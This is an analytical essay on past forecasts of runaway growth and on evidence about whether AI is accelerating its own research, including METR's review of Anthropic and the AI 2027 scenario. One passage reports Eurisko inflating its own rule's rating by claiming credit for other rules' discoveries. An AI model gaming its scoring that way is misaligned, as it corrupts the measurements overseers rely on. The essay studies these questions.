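In a chapter written in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams tried to formulate a law of acceleration. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. If progress continued as it had since 1800, he thought, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied the world's power almost 6,000-fold between 1900 and 2025. World energy use rose about fifteenfold over that period, and more efficient engines account for only a little of the difference.

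In a 1909 essay, Adams divided history into phases, each with a length in years equal to the square root of the previous phase's length. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last about 17 years and the final "ethereal" phase about four, so thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams allowed that the mechanical phase might last another century. The next two phases would then take 20 and 4.5 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2025.

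Both dates have passed without any sign of such a limit. The rule's results also depend on the unit of time, and Adams gave no reason for choosing years. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so counting in months would make the electric phase last five years instead of 17.

### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, had both a mechanism and data. In most species, crowding slows population growth because the animals compete for food. In 1960 the three argued in *Science* that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the dangers around it. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

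dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

They fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. This gave k = 0.99, which makes the loop strength about 2, well above the threshold of 1. The solution, with t as the year, is:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. Each doubling takes about half the remaining time. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960, and under the formula it would shrink to five years by 2016 and half a year by late 2025.

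The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. According to a report in *Science*, quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked for a suitable day near the middle of that range and found Friday 13 November 2026, his birthday.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

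| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion |

The last figure follows from Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which gives 8.30 billion for July and growth of 0.83% a year.

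### Why the equation fitted, and what it left out

The formula matched the historical estimates with a typical error of about 7%. It fit well partly because the feedback between population and technology, which Kremer later modelled, was probably real, and partly because the three researchers could adjust three numbers to fit estimates that were often rough. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that growth followed this kind of curve only from about 1700. The curve from that period gives a date of 2030, so three centuries of data are enough to produce nearly the same date, and the older estimates add little support.

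The equation stayed accurate long after 1960. Umpleby, who followed its progress, titled a 1987 article *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026) that the equation began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

By then the mechanism had been failing for about 25 years. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, but the population was above the formula's prediction at the time and took decades to fall below it. In 1993 the population almost exactly matched the formula, but it was growing by about 1.5% a year rather than the 3% the formula implied. Checking the growth rate would have revealed the failure much sooner than checking the total population.

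The forecast left out parents' choices. The month the article appeared, a woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that if women could decide how many children to have, overpopulation would soon stop being a problem. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found the letter in von Foerster's papers. The article itself had said that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, and Shendruk reports that the rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

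Von Foerster may not have expected his "doomsday" prediction to come true. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with him and says the date was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed equation cannot describe people who can change their behaviour, and to persuade them to change it.

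Scott Alexander takes the equation more seriously in his essay *1960* (2019). He argues that population and technology really were driving each other towards a singularity, but population growth slowed before they reached it. In his account, industry could not make up for the resulting shortage of researchers, but AI might restart the loop because money could then buy machines that do research.

### Drexler's assemblers and Lenat's Eurisko

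In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build things by putting atoms in place. Some could build copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make one copy, a single assembler would become 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. Drexler added that they would run out of chemicals long before then.

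Drexler did not commit to a date, and forty years later nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that one could never work, because its manipulators would be too thick and would stick to the atoms they moved. Drexler answered that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, so the proposal no longer involved runaway replication. Drexler's replicators, like the NASA group's lunar factories, would have multiplied without improving.

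Douglas Lenat designed his program Eurisko to keep improving itself by revising its own rules of thumb. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics with fixed rules and run out of discoveries. In 1981 Eurisko won its first tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller with a fleet of many small, slow, heavily armed ships, and it won again the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%. Eurisko also found a new design for a three-dimensional circuit.

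One of Eurisko's new rules got a high rating by adding its own name to the list of creators for discoveries that other rules had made, so Lenat had to protect part of the program from such changes. He and John Seely Brown later gave a deeper reason for the stall. AM made small changes to short programs, which in the language it used often represented sensible mathematical ideas. Rules of thumb were longer and more complicated, so small changes to them seldom produced anything useful. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, to supply the knowledge that Eurisko had lacked. Cyc accumulated millions of statements over the following decades but did not begin to improve itself rapidly either.

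### Vinge, Kurzweil and Hanson

The mathematician I. J. Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It did not appear before 2005. Whether it will appear by 2030 is still open, since AI systems now do better than people at many tasks but not at all of them.

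Vinge also said that if a singularity was impossible, computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate enough of the design work. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, but the cause was heat, and the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil called his version the law of accelerating returns. He argued that people use the products of one stage of technology to create the next, and success attracts more money, so the exponential growth rate itself increases. When one technique reaches its limit, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. Neither date has arrived.

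In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 20,000 trillion calculations a second. A graphics card at about that price in 2019 did roughly 13 trillion, about 1,500 times fewer, or some 200 times fewer if low-precision arithmetic counts. Kurzweil rated 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, asked volunteers to judge the predictions for 2019, they rated more than half as false. The central claim of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns also has weak support, because chip density grew at a steady percentage rate for four decades instead of a rising one.

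In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson modeled the same long history as three periods of steady exponential growth in world output, separated by sudden jumps in the growth rate. Output doubled about every 225,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 6 to 15 years under industry, depending on the estimate. In each period, output grew by a factor of a few hundred before the next period began. Hanson said this "weakly suggests" that a new period could begin within a century, with output doubling in days. His forecast is based on only two jumps and is not due for decades. Unlike von Foerster's curve, Hanson's model never reaches infinity. It also implies little warning of the next jump, because growth is steady until the jump begins.

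### Moore's forecast and the slowdowns that did not come

Gordon Moore also extended a curve, and did much better. In 1965 he had only a handful of data points, which showed the number of components on a chip doubling every year. He predicted ten more doublings by 1975, from about 60 components to 65,000, and by his later count there were nine. He then revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, which held for about four decades.

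Predictions of limits have failed too. In 1838, G. H. Palmer calculated that the best Cornish steam engines could not exist. According to Slashdot's extract from *Science*, the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in 1962 that events would prove von Foerster's forecast unreliable in record time. The forecast then stayed accurate for thirty years. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's best score on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by the middle of 2022, but the score was 50%.

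### AI 2027 so far

The best-known recent forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years to 2026, which *Introducing AI 2027* describes as garbled in places but basically reasonable. In the new scenario, AI takes over all coding at the leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans, by the end of that year.

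In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 had been 58 to 66% as fast as in the group's AI 2027 scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the group expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. The paper also gives co-author Eli Lifland's personal estimate, which is later, with full automation of coding in the early 2030s and a takeoff lasting about two years.

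The score may be somewhat harsh. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI helped programmers in early 2025, because it made the estimate before a study by the evaluator METR found that AI tools slowed some of them down. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, three of the authors pushed back their dates for superhuman coding during 2025, and two of them brought theirs forward again in early 2026.

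By November the AI 2027 scenario looked better. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the scenario, and notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The comparison with AI 2027 is loose, because METR estimated the overall pace of improvement, while the scenario gives only AI's effect on algorithms.

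The forecast has therefore been fairly accurate about the period before the takeoff. Its boldest claim, that less than a year will separate automated coding from superintelligence, cannot be judged before the end of 2027.

### How much the record can show

The main predictions of a runaway that have clearly expired are those of Adams, Good and von Foerster; Butler and Drexler set no deadline. Three failures are weak evidence, because even if such predictions came true a quarter of the time, three in a row would fail 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). These three may also not be typical, since they are famous partly because they were bold or had a memorable date. And even if a runaway does happen one day, every prediction that set an earlier date will have failed.

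In their failed forecasts, Adams and von Foerster each extended a curve without modelling the input that kept it going. Moore did the same, but chipmakers kept supplying the input, raising their research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Population did not keep growing at the rate von Foerster's equation required. Both Moore's and von Foerster's curves fitted the past data well, so the fit did not show which forecast would fail.

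The AI Futures Project has tried to avoid this mistake. It models the growth of computing power and human labour, expects both to slow, and adds the research that AI might do in their place. Its predicted dates could still be wrong if AI turns out to be a poorer or better substitute than the project assumes.

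## What AI now contributes to AI research

How far AI can replace human researchers depends on which parts of their work it can do. A typical project at an AI company starts with an idea for training models better. Someone writes the code, tests it on small models, finds out what went wrong, and decides whether the results justify using the idea in a much larger and more expensive training run. AI systems now help with all of these steps, though far more with some than others.

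AI systems contribute most through coding. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI systems are also good at problems with a clear score to improve, such as making a low-level program run faster on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues note that in companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem. The possible gain is sometimes small, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The models still fail most complex debugging problems.

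The evidence on research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which AI's ideas were rated highly compared with those of human researchers. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who had AI attempt whole projects and found it weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Anthropic has compared its researchers' decisions with those of its Claude models. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

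People still run the most important projects. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it found that AI had not yet carried out a major, high-impact training task on its own, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can make AI systems look more independent than they are. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with company data on real work. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%, measured by how long they would take a person. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,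 METR's testers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Output, research and progress

When people say that AI has doubled the speed of AI research, they may mean any of three things. Output per engineer is how much code or other work each person produces. The speed of research is how quickly a company finds better ways to build models. The speed of progress is how quickly the models' abilities grow.

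Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This measure of output gives little direct evidence about research, because AI may write longer code than people do, and engineers who can test ideas easily may write code for many that lead nowhere.

Amdahl's law helps estimate how large the gap could be. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and every discovery needs fixed amounts of code and other work, even instant coding could at most double the output of both discoveries and code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that engineers now write much more code for each discovery. If the extra code can partly replace the other work, and the two contribute equally, research speeds up by the square root of eight, or 2.8 times. If most of the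 extra code is unnecessary, the gain is smaller.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers researchers' productivity from the pace of AI progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more computation. If each contributes half of the progress and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If these matter equally and a company cannot run more experiments, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling that pace takes nine times as much work.

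Cotra's own range for how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the speed of progress is 4 to 9 times. The figure could now be about 10, because faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed formula, but it is clear that progress speeds up by less than productivity rises.

### What engineers report

Most estimates of productivity come from asking people how much AI helps them.

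| People asked | Date | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 2 times (median), over 3 times (mean) |
| Technical workers in a METR survey | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff in informal polls | October 2026 | Up to 12 times |

The trend is upwards, but the individual numbers are doubtful. *wunan's Shortform* reproduces a comment by the AI safety researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the first of these figures was inflated. METR gave the October polls little weight because staff had answered without much thought. METR (2026) had earlier criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report that the risk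 of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence.

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 is the main reason to distrust people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

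In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), programmers who had also taken part in the original trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and so withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but still good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

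Outside estimates have tended to be lower than the companies' own. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post from shortly before the Mythos announcement, puts the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

Experts and forecasters did not expect progress to speed up sharply either. In August 2025 METR asked AI experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that effective computation, which combines better algorithms with more computing power, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters.

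### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Just over a year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the most detailed outside evidence so far on the speed of progress. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

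The equivalent of two and a half full-time researchers worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The researchers studied data on training, computation and staffing, and the test scores of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They did not have free access to Anthropic's systems, and the company could refuse their requests.

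The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, created by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many tests into one score, using a statistical method that places models and tests on the same scale so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of unofficial notes. To measure acceleration, analysts fit a line with one bend to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one. For example, an increase from 10 points a year to 19 would give a ratio of 1.9.

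METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and the bend in October 2025. Changing the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, while including unreleased models raised it. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic document, which left out the newest unreleased models, put the ratio at about 1.7.

METR's overall judgment that the pace had roughly doubled applies only to well-specified tasks, and progress may be slower on less clearly defined work. Anthropic may also have fitted its models too closely to the kinds of problems in the tests, which would make the estimate too high.

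Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose the removal and to publish its main conclusions. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

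Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In a private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

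The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

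### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

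One such cause could be reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems step by step. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, that OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this method. Hardly anyone credited AI systems with doing the research then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

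This explanation has some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore apparently double the pace of progress without AI doing the research. The explanation would also help account for why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR warned that Anthropic's relatively slow earlier progress might have inflated the 1.9 figure.

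A second acceleration at OpenAI would be much harder to explain this way, because OpenAI has already had its gains from introducing reasoning training. METR also had reasons for crediting AI with most of Anthropic's current speed, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted them. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much less confident about why.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

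Even if AI caused all of the acceleration, progress might not keep getting faster. Anthropic's staff and computation were also growing, and a feedback loop below the critical strength can raise the pace while outside inputs grow. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close the loop was to sustaining its own acceleration, using public figures and the public version of the Epoch index.

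They first calculated how much each extra point on the index would have to add to research effort:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore takes about twice the research effort.
2. Models trained with twice the computation score about 4.5 points higher. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computation, doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points.
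3. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again. In continuous terms, that is ln 2 / 4.5, or about 15% a point.

They then estimated how much each point had added in practice. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview survey, and spreading that gain over 16 points gives about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). At that rate, the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

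The 9% is the weaker of the two figures, because it depends on the staff's opinion of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Research also depends on experiments, so it should speed up less than the staff's own work.

But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. The gain was probably less concentrated than that, but the effect per point could still have recently risen above the threshold without the average showing it.

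The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It relies on an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which covers only the first stage of training. One newer estimate for the whole process is tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster recently, because companies now use much more computation to run AI researchers and coders, and that would raise the threshold again. The calculation gives some reason to think that the loop was still too weak in September 2026, but plausible changes to its inputs could reverse the result.

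METR's findings at Anthropic, published two months later, suggest that at least part of the loop is stronger than many researchers had thought. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks better models add far more to research labour than he had assumed. He changed his mind only slightly about how much that labour can achieve without more computing power for experiments, and considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

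AI companies could make these estimates much more reliable by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on how much any company spends on running AI models for research.

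## Which features of the AI loop have earlier counterparts and which have none

We cannot yet tell from public data whether AI's feedback loop can sustain itself. The older loops provide some further evidence, but how much depends on how closely AI resembles them. The cycle times in this table are rough because a cycle is harder to define for a printing press than for a chip.

| Loop | What it feeds back | Main outside inputs | Time per cycle | What slowed it |
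|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | More accurate parts | Mechanics, customers with new problems | Years to decades | Scarce skill, waits for new customers |
| Coal, steam and iron | Cheaper fuel, metal and power | Inventors, miners, coal seams | Decades between engine designs | Limits of each design, coal cut by hand |
| Mass production | Experience and sales | Growing markets, new designs | Years per doubling of output | Buyers' weakening response to price cuts |
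| Computer chips | Faster computers for design | Engineers, physics, factories | About two years | Harder research, which needed 18 times the effort |
| Compilers | Faster and easier programming | Programmers' ideas | Years between real gains | Few gains left after the early ones |
| Scientific instruments | Discoveries useful to instrument makers | Theory, public money | One to two decades | The rising cost of the next machine |
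| Printing | Knowledge of other crafts | Authors, metalworkers | Centuries | Printing methods that hardly changed |
| Farming and population | More people to have ideas | Land | A human generation | Richer families having fewer children |
| AI | Research work | Researchers, chips, power, money | Seconds to decades | Unknown |

Ord describes how long different improvements to AI take. Improving a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, can take seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips would take decades.

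### What AI shares with the older loops

Like the software that laid out Intel's processors, AI does only part of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, which left people doing or closely supervising about three quarters of the work.

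AI research also gets harder as it advances. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

Finally, AI depends on factories and capital that it does not supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Software alone cannot overcome such obstacles, just as Intel's designers could not print chips without ASML's machines.

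### Good's argument

The case that AI is different goes back to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes its central paragraph in full. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

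The argument needs each machine to be enough of an improvement to keep the process going. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky also quotes, made this explicit: an increase in a system's intelligence has to produce a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good gave no reason to expect that. Recent versions of the argument no longer require a machine that surpasses people at everything. They rest on four premises:

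1. Designing AI is intellectual work that AI can do.
2. AI can therefore supply the research labour that earlier technologies drew from outside.
3. The returns to research on AI are high enough for the loop to sustain itself.
4. No other input takes over as the bottleneck.

### Whether AI can do the work of designing AI

Yudkowsky points out that farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could reinvest the gains in a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could reinvest its gains in all three, by running on more hardware, running faster or using better software. On this view, every loop in the historical record depended on a human mind that stayed fixed, so the record may be of little use for predicting a loop with no fixed part.

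One can object that the difference is only a matter of degree. Calculating was intellectual work too, and electronic computers took it over completely without setting off an explosion. Ted Chiang makes a similar point with his comparison to compilers. Chan and colleagues accept that better chips already power better tools for designing chips, but they suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over.

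AI has already gone well beyond calculation. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that proposed research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, a blog post that campaigns for a slowdown, Linch (2026) takes METR's findings at Anthropic as a sign that AI research is more like a well-defined field such as mathematics than like running a business. If so, AI could do most of the work of designing AI before it can do most other jobs, and the argument would not need Good's machine that surpasses everyone at everything.

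### Whether AI can supply the research labour

Of the earlier technologies in the table, only farming produced researchers, and it took a generation to do so. An AI company can make another AI researcher by running another copy of a model. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million of these researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the small pieces of text that language models read and write. The estimate divides that figure by about 500,000, the number of tokens that models produced in up to eight hours of work in one set of research tests.

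The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power to run than the models in the tests, and that all of the available computing power goes to research. Even so, the number could be a hundred times smaller and still exceed the human workforce.

A harder objection is that having more researchers may not make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli observes that the Jones equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people would believe that. AI researchers say that good colleagues have "taste", a sense of which problems matter and which results to trust. Taste is hard to train because nobody can check it quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check,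 such as making a model run faster, and least with work that is hard to check, such as inventing an architecture that researchers must train at scale before they know whether it works.

The evidence on judgement is better than this objection suggests. Besides Anthropic's comparison of its models with its own researchers, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI sometimes predicted more accurately than experts which research ideas would succeed. Tadepalli also tries to measure how quickly AI is taking over the tasks that only people can do. Combining the growth of AI's time horizon with the lengths of 96 test tasks implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After adjusting for the growth that came from more computation, Tadepalli finds that AI is taking over tasks about 3.5 times as fast as a self-sustaining loop would require, with a 95% interval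 from 0.6 to 8.2.

This method ranks tasks only by how long they take a person. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to choose which of two ideas deserves an expensive training run, yet that choice could be among the last things AI learns to do well. So the estimate is good evidence about long projects with clear goals but weaker evidence about this kind of judgment.

### Whether the returns to research are high enough

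If AI does all the research on AI software, software that is 1% more efficient lets the same chips do 1% more research. The loop then sustains itself if the return to research is above 1.

Chip research had a return of about 5, but a 1% rise in density came with only a 0.19% rise in research effort. AI software could produce the same feedback with a much lower return, because a much larger share of each gain would go back into research.

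In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the return for several kinds of software by comparing how fast the software improved with how fast research on it grew. Tadepalli lists their result alongside earlier and later ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden (*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, 2025).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
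|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true return could differ. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software probably came from hardware. That would make the estimates too high for a period when hardware stays fixed. Most also leave out improvements made after pretraining, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting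 people who had published in a field, which could make their estimates too high or too low.

Progress speeds up much sooner with a return of 1.4 than with one of 1.07. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures, which gives a return of about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about nine doublings, or 17 months. With a return of 1.07, each doubling would take about 95% as long as the last. Reaching the same speed would take about seven years and 47 doublings, which is a hundred-trillion-fold improvement in efficiency. Software would surely meet some limit first. A return just above 1 therefore meets the condition for acceleration but doesn't produce what most people would call an explosion.

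Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the published ranges, and in 49% of them AI took over tasks and improved in efficiency fast enough to pass both tests. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges describe noisy data about the past. The result depended mostly on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. The loop sustained itself in none of the cases where that rate was in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. A few AI companies could narrow this uncertainty considerably using their own records.

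### Whether another input becomes the bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so their research needs computation as well as thought. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went on experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a released model. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a hundredfold, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips.

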